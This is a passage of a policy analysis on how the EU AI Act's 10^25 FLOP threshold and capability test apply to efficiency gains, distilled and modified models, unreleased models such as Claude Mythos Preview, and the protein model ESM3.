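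All of this evidence comes from models released before 2026, and progress may have sped up since. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have not accelerated as much, as 机器之心 notes, so multiplying the yearly gains by seven would be a mistake.

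### What this does to a fixed threshold

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in log 10 / log g years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 after about 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold each year, after one year if it improves tenfold, and after about 7 months if it improves 60-fold. Even 2.1 years is a short time by the standards of EU lawmaking.

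A provider can now do much more below the threshold than DeepSeek could in 2024. A run of just under 10^25 FLOP uses three times as much compute as V3's main run. If efficiency has improved threefold a year in the two years since, the newer run has about 27 times V3's effective compute. If it has improved tenfold a year, the newer run has about 300 times as much.

### The frontier moves as well

This calculation is about matching today's best models. By the time a model trained below the threshold matches them, the best models will be better too, which raises the level of capability the Act's test requires.

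Suppose two companies have equally good methods, but one trains with 10^26 FLOP and the other with 10^25. An improvement that both adopt multiplies their effective compute by the same factor, so the first stays ten times ahead. If neither company's compute grows, the second always trails by the times calculated above, between 7 months and 2.1 years. The compute used to train frontier models has historically doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). If only the leader's compute grew at that rate, it would be 40 times ahead after a year and 160 times after two.

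Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little or even do harm at small scale. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern continued to 10^26 FLOP, the company with more compute would gain more from the same idea. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the threshold, so they are weak evidence about models near it.

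The richest companies are also pulling ahead in total computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, although the leading developers together probably still had less than half of the total.

Even if developers use more compute in total, their individual training runs need not grow. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, because better methods now drive most of the growth in capability. Developers would still want enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, the gap in training compute between a model just below the EU threshold and the frontier could stay at a factor of ten or less.

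To close even a tenfold compute gap, a provider needs methods up to ten times as efficient as the leader's, or has to make up the difference with distillation or more inference. The companies that can run the most experiments are probably the most likely to find such methods. So the first model to match the frontier on less than 10^25 FLOP may well come from a company that already has larger models in the stricter class, in which case the AI Office would at least know which company to ask.

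### Strong models in late 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

This does not place them below 10^25 FLOP, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would fit the statement and still be at nine times the EU threshold. The statement matters more for US state laws that use a threshold of 10^26, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic has recommended lowering that threshold to 10^25 since June. McCandlish said the change might bring more Claude models under the rules, which implies that some of them probably lie between the two thresholds.

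backslashN (2026) writes in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. But "most" does not mean all, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He roughly guesses that matching Claude Fable 5 would take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the better methods that became available in 2026. If so, a provider below the EU threshold would need another tenfold gain in efficiency to match a model that Anthropic has already surpassed.

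Open models are easier to examine, because anyone can download them and count their parameters. On 1 September 2026, the best open model was 5 points behind the best closed model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The average gap has been 8 points, or about four months. The September gap may have widened since, as Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on the index in the autumn (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

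An open model can still exceed the threshold. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, when Moonshot published its weights in July. Moonshot's own technical report put it slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed how many it used, but K3 is probably over the threshold, because DeepSeek used almost that many for a much smaller model in 2024 and K3 also went through large-scale reinforcement learning.

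As of early December 2026, no public estimate seems to put any of the strongest current models below 10^25 FLOP. This may be because companies rarely publish the details needed to estimate training compute, rather than because every such model is above the threshold. A mixture-of-experts model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 could train on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3, before its main training run reached the threshold. If the best models below the threshold are no better than the best open models, they trail the frontier by at least as much as open models do, which is about four months.

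A model a few months behind the frontier can still do damage. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, another Chinese open model, can do many of the same programming tasks as the leading closed models. In a controlled Epoch AI test described by Bogaart and colleagues, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3's training compute does not appear to be public either.

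## When a model is distilled or built on another, whose compute counts?

A provider that distils its model from a stronger one does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines excludes it from the new model's cumulative training compute. A provider can therefore stay well below 10^25 FLOP while distilling from a model far above it. However, the compute used to generate the stronger model's answers usually counts, and it can exceed the compute used to train the new model.

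### How distillation works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary training, the only feedback is which token came next in the text. If the training text contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training raises the probability the model gives "Canberra" after the first five words.

In distillation, a second model, the teacher, reads the same words and produces its own probabilities: perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and 4% for everything else. The developer then adjusts the new model, the student, to reduce

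loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. This gives the student more information from each token, for example that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not.

A simpler method needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many prompts, filters out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest as if people had written them. This also works with closed models, whose owners rarely give customers the full probabilities.

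With either method, the developer uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token to run the teacher and about 6 to train the student. It does not have to repeat the teacher's training.

### What students gain and what they miss

Companies like small models because they are cheap to run, but ordinary training takes many trillions of tokens to make a small model good. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tests whether distillation can produce equally good small models more efficiently. In experiments on student models with 143 million to 7.75 billion parameters, the best distillation recipes were up to three times as efficient as the best ordinary training.

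According to *Distillation Scaling Laws*, distillation has that advantage only up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. Even below that amount, a company that would have to train a teacher for only one student generally does better to train the student in the ordinary way.

DeepSeek tried distillation on larger models in January 2025. It fine-tuned several open models from other companies on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and reported these scores, in per cent, on a US mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond):

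| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 |

The larger student came within about 10 points of its teacher on both tests and easily beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning. The smallest student learned far less. Its score of 33.8% on GPQA is not much better than guessing, since each question has four options.

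The compute involved was tiny. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter student took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. (The student had already been through its original developer's much larger training run.)

Small student models can also do well on one test without becoming broadly capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on synthetic data using about 2% of the original training compute. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68%. But they conclude that smaller models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across subjects, so a student's scores in the subject it was taught can make it look closer to its teacher than it is.

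### What the Commission counts

Under the general rule in Annex A.1, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly updates the model's parameters always counts. (The rules are in paragraphs 118 to 122, although the guidelines' cross-references point to 115 and 116.)

If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the European Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it discarded, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 would have to count all 100. The provider should also count the compute used to produce any existing weights it uses, whether it merges several models or starts training from another model's parameters.

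Several things do not count:

- training the teacher
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since a provider may not be able to tell it from other public text
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning

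The Commission says this list may change as technology evolves.

The distinction between discarded data and failed experiments looks hard to enforce. Suppose a provider generates five batches of synthetic data and trains only on the last. The compute used for the first four counts if they were part of a selection process, but not if they were failed experiments. The provider's records may be the only evidence of which they were.

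Whether the teacher's training compute counts also depends on how the student uses the teacher. Some developers make a small model by cutting the less useful parts out of a large one and then distilling the original into what remains. That student starts from existing weights, so the large model's training compute appears to count. If the developer starts from random weights and uses only the large model's outputs, that compute does not.

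The annex does not mention the probabilities that a teacher assigns to existing text, which are not obviously "synthetic data". The general rule probably includes the compute for producing them, because they contribute to the student's capabilities and the exclusion covers only the teacher's training. The annex also does not specify whether a provider can publish its own synthetic data and then leave out the compute that produced it. The wording seems to allow this, although the Commission's reason for the exemption makes little sense for a provider that knows exactly where the data came from.

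### The sum for one student

Suppose a company trains a student model with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text generated by a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters, and keeps the text private. Training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) | 2.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
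| Generating the text | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | Given | 5 × 10^25 | No |

The total that counts is 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 41% of the threshold. Adding the teacher's training compute would bring the total to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

This assumes that the company uses all the text the teacher generates. If it keeps only one token in ten, as in the Commission's example, generating the text alone takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the student over the threshold. The student reaches the threshold once the teacher generates about four tokens for every one the company keeps. A provider that filters heavily may therefore have to notify the Commission because of the compute used, even if the student's own training run is small.

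### What the Commission's scientific advisers recommended

According to the Joint Research Centre, the study by Erben and colleagues is one of six by outside experts that informed the guidelines. Under its test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are made for that model and depend on its current state.

The study and the guidelines agree on how to treat the teacher's training. If the teacher stays fixed while the student learns, Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. They would count the training of both models if each learns from the other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one model produces fakes and the other learns to detect them.

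They disagree with the Commission about synthetic text. A stored data set can train any number of models, so they treat it like text written by people and would leave out the compute used to generate it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which expressly lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. The Commission could hardly have followed their advice without ignoring the recital.

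The advice would also, oddly, treat a fixed teacher's text and probabilities differently, even though a developer can store and reuse both. In the example above, the student's total would fall to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP if the teacher supplied text, but stay at 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP if it supplied probabilities, because the study lists probabilities among the inputs that count. The study includes distillation among the problems that still need work.

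The study and the Commission also differ on how to count the compute used to train existing weights. If a company combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, the study's method would count only the largest model's compute, or 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's wording suggests counting the sum, 10^26. The Commission's approach may overstate what the combined model can do, but Erben and colleagues admit that theirs could let a company hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

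They would also spare providers from tracking techniques in detail when these total less than 20% of all compute. This would save paperwork, but a technique can matter even if it uses little compute. Their own example is Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers trained it to prefer answers that other models had rated highly. That step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised Tülu's average score from 58.2 to 61.2.

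### Distilling one's own model

A company that distils its own large model has to determine whether the student counts as a new model. Paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. To resolve this, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider develops downstream of that run as part of the same model.

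If the 70-billion-parameter student counts as the same model as its teacher, it is in the stricter class with the teacher, and its own compute hardly matters. If it counts as a separate model, its compute is 41% of the threshold.

The best guide is probably the footnote that defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. Under that definition, a student that starts from random weights and trains on 5 trillion tokens seems to have its own large pre-training run, and therefore its own lifecycle, while a student made by pruning the teacher and training it a little further does not. Many cases will fall in between, and the guidelines contain no test for them.

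The annex adds to the confusion by excluding the teacher's training compute "whether or not" teacher and student are the same model. But if they are the same model, the teacher's training updated that model's parameters, and compute used for that always counts. A provider would be unwise to rely on the exclusion in that case.

### Modifying another company's model

The lifecycle rule covers only the original provider and those working on its behalf. Under paragraph 63 of the European Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning open weights, becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

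The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the new provider's general documentation then has to cover only the modification. But if the original model is in the stricter class, the new provider must also notify the Commission and meet the extra duties.

Few modifications are that large. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student was built from a Qwen model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^24, about 1,500 times the estimate above for DeepSeek's fine-tuning. Under the one-third rule, DeepSeek would not be the provider of the resulting model, even though its fine-tuning made the model good at competition mathematics.

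*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed a lower fraction, 15%, for a similar rule in the United States. It uses a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute^(−0.15), so 14.4% more compute reduces the loss by 2%, which they consider the smallest improvement that is clearly more than noise. A third more compute, the EU's fraction, reduces it by about 4%, so the EU rule misses some modifications that measurably improve a model. Both rules treat a modification as if it were more pre-training, though, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning would have fallen below either fraction.

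An alternative is to measure how much the modification changed the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another of the six studies, discusses comparing a model's capabilities or its answers to individual questions before and after the modification. It also considers proxies such as compute and data, which are easier to check.

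The one-third rule has a fallback for companies that do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. They use a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is in the stricter class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is not. The first figure is 100 times the second, and without a published list of models in the stricter class, a company may not know which one applies.

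The fallback can also set a much lower limit than the rule it replaces. If an original model in the stricter class took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that knows this figure can use up to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't can use only a fifth as much.

A model can pass the threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25. The second company is not a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the first does not have to count compute that another company adds later. With one modifier, the total can reach at most about 1.33 × 10^25, so this gap is small. The guidelines do not say what happens if several companies modify the model one after another.

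A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It must then count the original compute as well as its own. For example, a company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold, so the company must notify the Commission.

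The rule probably does not apply to distillation from a model's outputs, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. If so, the Commission does not presume that a model distilled from one in the stricter class has high-impact capabilities, however much it learned from its teacher.

### Distilling a model behind an interface

When a provider distils another company's closed model, it knows how much text it received and kept. It usually does not know how many active parameters the teacher has, and it may not see all the reasoning the teacher generated before answering. The annex makes no exception for compute used on somebody else's computers, so it appears that the provider must count compute it cannot measure. Erben and colleagues note that methods based on hardware records fail when the hardware belongs to somebody else. They mention UltraFeedback, a data set that drew on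 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

A rough upper limit on the teacher's size is often enough. The student in the example uses 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training, which leaves 7.9 × 10^24 for generating the text. At 5 trillion tokens with none discarded, the teacher would need about 790 billion active parameters to use the remainder. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has about 104 billion. If the provider can show that the teacher is very unlikely to have 790 billion, it does not need the exact parameter count.

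Estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold are harder to handle. If the teacher could have between 100 billion and 500 billion active parameters and the provider keeps one token in three, the total is between 5.1 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25. That range is too wide for any estimate to stay within the Commission's 30% error margin, but the provider can still record its assumptions, as the Commission asks.

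The provider knows which model its student model learned from. If it trained the student on trillions of tokens from one of the strongest models, it has good reason to think the student may be more capable than one would expect from its compute.

### Do the rules leave a loophole?

Before the Commission's guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos argued that the Act did not deal with models that learn from other models. They described two ways around the threshold. A company can use distillation to improve a model below the threshold instead of training a larger one. Or it can train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. The Commission has since decided that the teacher's training does not count, which leaves much of this gap open.

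The Act may still apply to an unreleased teacher. In paragraph 53, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A teacher whose outputs are indispensable to a commercial student might meet that description, and the company would then have to notify the Commission of the teacher. Nobody seems to have tested this reading. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that avoiding the Act by not releasing the teacher depends on how thoroughly regulators check for unreleased models.

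*Distillation Scaling Laws* suggests that training a teacher for a single student wastes compute, so few companies would do it just to avoid the stricter duties. A company is more likely to use this workaround if it wants the large teacher anyway, for research or to train a whole family of students.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose applying the stricter duties to every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. Alternatively, they propose lowering the threshold for student models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. They estimate that distillation reduces compute by up to a factor of ten, which would give an EU threshold of 10^24 FLOP. They make a similar proposal for model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. They estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute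 and suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP to be cautious.

The tenfold figure is probably too high as a general rule. It is based partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and a smaller student is not necessarily as good. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. With that figure, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24, and the student in the example, at 4.1 × 10^24, would be just above it.

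The main objection to counting all upstream compute is that weak models would exceed the threshold. Suppose the same teacher generates 1 trillion tokens for a student with 1 billion parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the 10^23 that indicates a general-purpose model. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^23. Adding the teacher's training brings the total to about 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold, for a model that might run on a phone. If the teacher has a hundred students, the same 5 × 10^25 counts toward each of them.

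The first repair has the same weakness, because it depends only on the teacher. Erben and colleagues consider it exceptionally difficult to work out how much of the compute in one model turns into better data for another. For example, two of DeepSeek's student models learned from the same teacher and the same examples, but one scored 72.6% on the mathematics test and the other 28.9%. A student with a strong teacher is therefore worth testing, but the teacher's strength is a poor basis for presuming that the student matches the frontier.

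## What does it mean to match the most advanced models?

Testing a model only helps if its provider knows what the model has to match. Article 3(64), in the European Commission's online text, sets the standard as the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". To apply it, a provider has to decide which models to compare its own with, whether to include models that laboratories have never released, which capabilities to compare, and on what date. The Commission considers that the standard rises over time and that a model meets it by being among the most advanced at the time. This helps with the choice of date but leaves most of the other questions open.

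### How many models are "the most advanced"?

If only the best model counts as most advanced, the stricter class would usually contain one model and exclude every competitor that scores a few points lower. But the definition uses the plural, "models", and the legislators are very unlikely to have wanted such a small class, because their compute threshold covers many more models.

A provider could instead compare its model with the top few. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticises the idea of using the top five in the Chatbot Arena rankings, where users vote on answers from unnamed models. Any such cutoff is arbitrary. When many models are about equally good, it may also exclude the sixth for scoring a fraction of a point below the first.

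Alternatively, every model above 10^25 FLOP could count as one of the most advanced, so a smaller model would have to match only the weakest of them. This has the advantage of using the one number in the Act. But companies can waste compute, and a single badly trained model would lower the standard for everybody. It would also be impossible to rebut the presumption. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but under this reading its model would be one of them by definition.

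In paragraph 38 of its guidelines, the European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". That points to a group at the top, but the Commission does not give its size. The equivalence is also circular: a provider needs to know the level to find out which models are in the group, and needs to know the group to find out the level. (A numerical test would have to break the circle by picking a reference model.)

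### Do unreleased models count?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of technology and security companies so that they could fix the software vulnerabilities the model was finding. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If matching the most advanced models means matching Mythos at cyberattacks, Opus 4.6 fell well short.

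The Act's exception for research and prototyping covers a model that a laboratory only experiments with. Such a model is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so it cannot be one of the most advanced ones, regardless of what anyone has recorded about it.

It is harder to tell whether a model has been placed on the market when a company is using it internally. The European Commission treats internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) discusses two ways the Act might cover internal models. A company might place a model on the market by building it into AI systems that it uses itself, or "placing on the market" might include any use in the provider's own business. Mythos Preview fell between internal use and general release, because other companies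 were using it. CMS finds it unclear whether the EU had any authority over the model, and thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the exception for research and testing before release.

Counting unreleased models among the most advanced raises the level that other models must match, so fewer released models reach it. Supporters of strict regulation may not want this effect. Treating Mythos Preview as a model on the EU market would have brought it under the rules, but it would also have given every other provider a better argument for staying outside them.

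A provider also cannot test a competitor's unreleased model, so it has to rely on whatever results the competitor publishes. The word "recorded" fits published results quite well, but it applies only to the models that a provider compares its own against. Under this wording, the provider's own model can have high-impact capabilities that nobody has measured yet.

### Every ability, the average, or one field?

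Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" without specifying whether a model has to match all of them. Suppose the leading model and two challengers have these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Challenger A | 88 | 86 | 69 | 81 |
| Challenger B | 60 | 60 | 75 | 65 |

If a model has to match the leader in every subject, neither challenger qualifies. If it has to match the leader's average, A qualifies, and if matching the leader in one subject is enough, both do.

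Requiring a match in every ability is too strict to be plausible. The best model in programming is not always the best in biology, so when there are several top models, each could fail to match the others in some ability.

The average fits the rest of the Act better, since both the definition of a general-purpose model and recital 111 stress generality. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Joint Research Centre, contains a proposal to combine the results of many benchmarks into a simple overall measure.

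But an average can hide the capability a regulator most wants to find. Challenger B is the best of the three at biology and mediocre at everything else, and its mediocre mathematics would not matter to someone planning a biological attack. GLM 5.3, the open model that built working attacks on Firefox, shows that a model can be behind overall and still be dangerous in one field.

If leading in any one field were enough, the class would include the best model for translating Latin, so somebody would have to list the fields that matter. Article 3(64) contains no such list. The code of practice does name four risks that providers in the stricter class must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A regulator could use these as the list, but they were written for providers already in the class, not as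 a test of who belongs there.

### The case of ESM3

ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale, is an extreme test of the idea that one field is enough. It works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user enters what is known and masks the rest, which the model fills in. For example, a researcher can describe a function and get back a new protein that might perform it. The three versions have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, while the larger two are available only through an interface with safety filters.

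In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 belongs in the stricter class. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.

Modest help at several steps of an attack can add up. If the steps are independent and a tool makes each of four steps 50% more likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes about five times as likely to succeed (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1). But nobody has measured how much ESM3 helps. Qureshi and colleagues rated the steps by their own judgement, based on the model's documentation, and they cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

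They give ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold, and attribute this figure to the smallest version. That looks like a mistake. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version instead, if that version was trained on slightly more than two passes through the data. This matters because Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the version anyone can download. They say it exceeds the Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models tenfold, but it is probably well below that indicator.

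Recital 98 supports classing ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Under it, models should count as displaying significant generality if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision, which includes filling in masked parts. ESM3 also performs several distinct tasks, such as generating sequences, predicting structures and labelling functions. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs.

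ESM3 seems to be out of scope under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission's indicator includes the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, because language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines' examples of models out of scope include ones trained specifically to play chess or to model weather patterns or physical systems, even with 10^24 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues concede that these examples closely match ESM3. There is an exception for broadly competent models that do not meet the indicator, but it does not obviously cover ESM3, because everything ESM3 does concerns proteins. If variety within one subject were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature could qualify too. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this does not settle whether ESM3 is in scope, since a language model can also read and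 write them.

Even if the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, the model would still have to match the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 cannot answer a question in English, so it would come last on an average across subjects. It would qualify only if the comparison were limited to protein design, where Qureshi and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work that presents it as a frontier model.

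Annex XIII gives some support for comparing a model with others of the same kind, because it refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality (kind of input and output). But the annex guides the Commission when it designates a model under Article 51(1)(b), which requires only "equivalent" capabilities or impact. The annex is not part of the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a), so a provider cannot simply assume that it applies when assessing its own model.

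Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently cover ESM3 in a meaningful way. They want the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, and to revise the guidelines so that wide competence within a specialised domain can count as general-purpose. The Commission could do both without new legislation. They also discuss amending the Act so that a model can enter the stricter class without being general-purpose, which would be more robust but slower.

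For now, EvolutionaryScale has little reason to notify anyone. A language model that leads only in biology is different because it is clearly general-purpose. Whether it belongs in the class depends only on whether leading in one field is enough, and the Commission has not answered that.

### A line that moves

The European Commission does not have a fixed level of high-impact capabilities in mind. Under paragraph 38 of its guidelines, the level should change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Under paragraph 39, it will consider whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", based on its training compute, how far that compute exceeds the threshold, and anything else that affects its capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark scores.

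The Commission wrote these paragraphs for providers above 10^25 FLOP who want to contest their classification, and the paragraphs work badly for models below that threshold. They refer to the time of notification, which doesn't exist if a provider does not notify. They would also count low compute as evidence that a model is not among the most advanced, even though the capability condition could catch a model that reaches the frontier on little compute and the threshold cannot. The Commission does not explain how it would weigh a low compute figure against a high benchmark score.

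The comparison date can also be a problem for models above the compute threshold. If a provider notifies the Commission in January, before training is complete, and releases the model in August, the Commission would be comparing the model's forecast abilities with a frontier that is seven months old by the release.

Article 51(1)(a) applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, and the present tense suggests that a model leaves the class when better ones overtake it. But Article 52, in the European Commission's online text, contains no procedure for removing a model that entered the class correctly, through its own capabilities, and later fell behind. The six-month reassessment is only for models that the Commission has designated. The Commission writes on its Service Desk that it may consider new information submitted after a notification, which might fill this gap in practice.

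Hacker and colleagues object to the moving line. A model can lose its status because a competitor released something better, while its users, its place in other companies' products and its potential for harm stay the same. Old models may even become less safe, because developers shift their attention to new ones and stop fixing vulnerabilities. Providers also cannot plan around obligations that depend on their competitors' release dates. Hacker and colleagues would prefer to fix the line at the best models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, or at a capability level that rises only slightly. They acknowledge that the Commission's guidelines reject this.

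If the standard were a fixed level of capability, many models would soon meet it. Suppose the best models of August 2024 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If efficiency has improved threefold a year in the 28 months since, the same capabilities now take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it has improved tenfold a year, they take about 9 × 10^22, below even the indicator for general-purpose models. Small companies would then be writing systemic risk assessments for models that are no longer advanced.

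One can also reasonably argue that a model adds less risk once better ones are freely available. The think tank CEPS (2026) estimates that open models match a frontier capability after about six months, and describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, but notes that early access to Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Some dangers also remain, because a model that can help to build a weapon is just as helpful after a better one comes out, and not every target will have improved its defences.

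A compromise would be to compare a model with the frontier once, when it reaches the market, and keep it in the class permanently if it matches. Older models would then stay in the class as the frontier advances, without new but unremarkable ones being added. The phrase "at the time of notification" is compatible with this, though the Commission has not said that the result of the comparison is permanent.

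### Is capability enough?

Hacker and colleagues argue that a model that matches the most advanced ones belongs in the stricter class only if it also poses a systemic risk. They admit that Article 51(1) seems to make capability sufficient, since a model has to meet only one of its conditions. But they think this would make little sense for a model that could not cause large-scale harm, for instance because its guardrails were nearly perfect. They also point to the separate definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be significant, able to spread at scale through the value chain, and specific to high-impact capabilities.

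The word "specific" does a lot of work here. Hardly any type of risk exists only at the frontier, so Hacker and colleagues settle on a matter of degree: a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Help with biological weapons would qualify if the best models help attackers much more. Hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, fit poorly. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated at a rate of 40% and the more advanced GPT-4 at 29%. (They add that a better model's errors may be more convincing, and so do more harm.)

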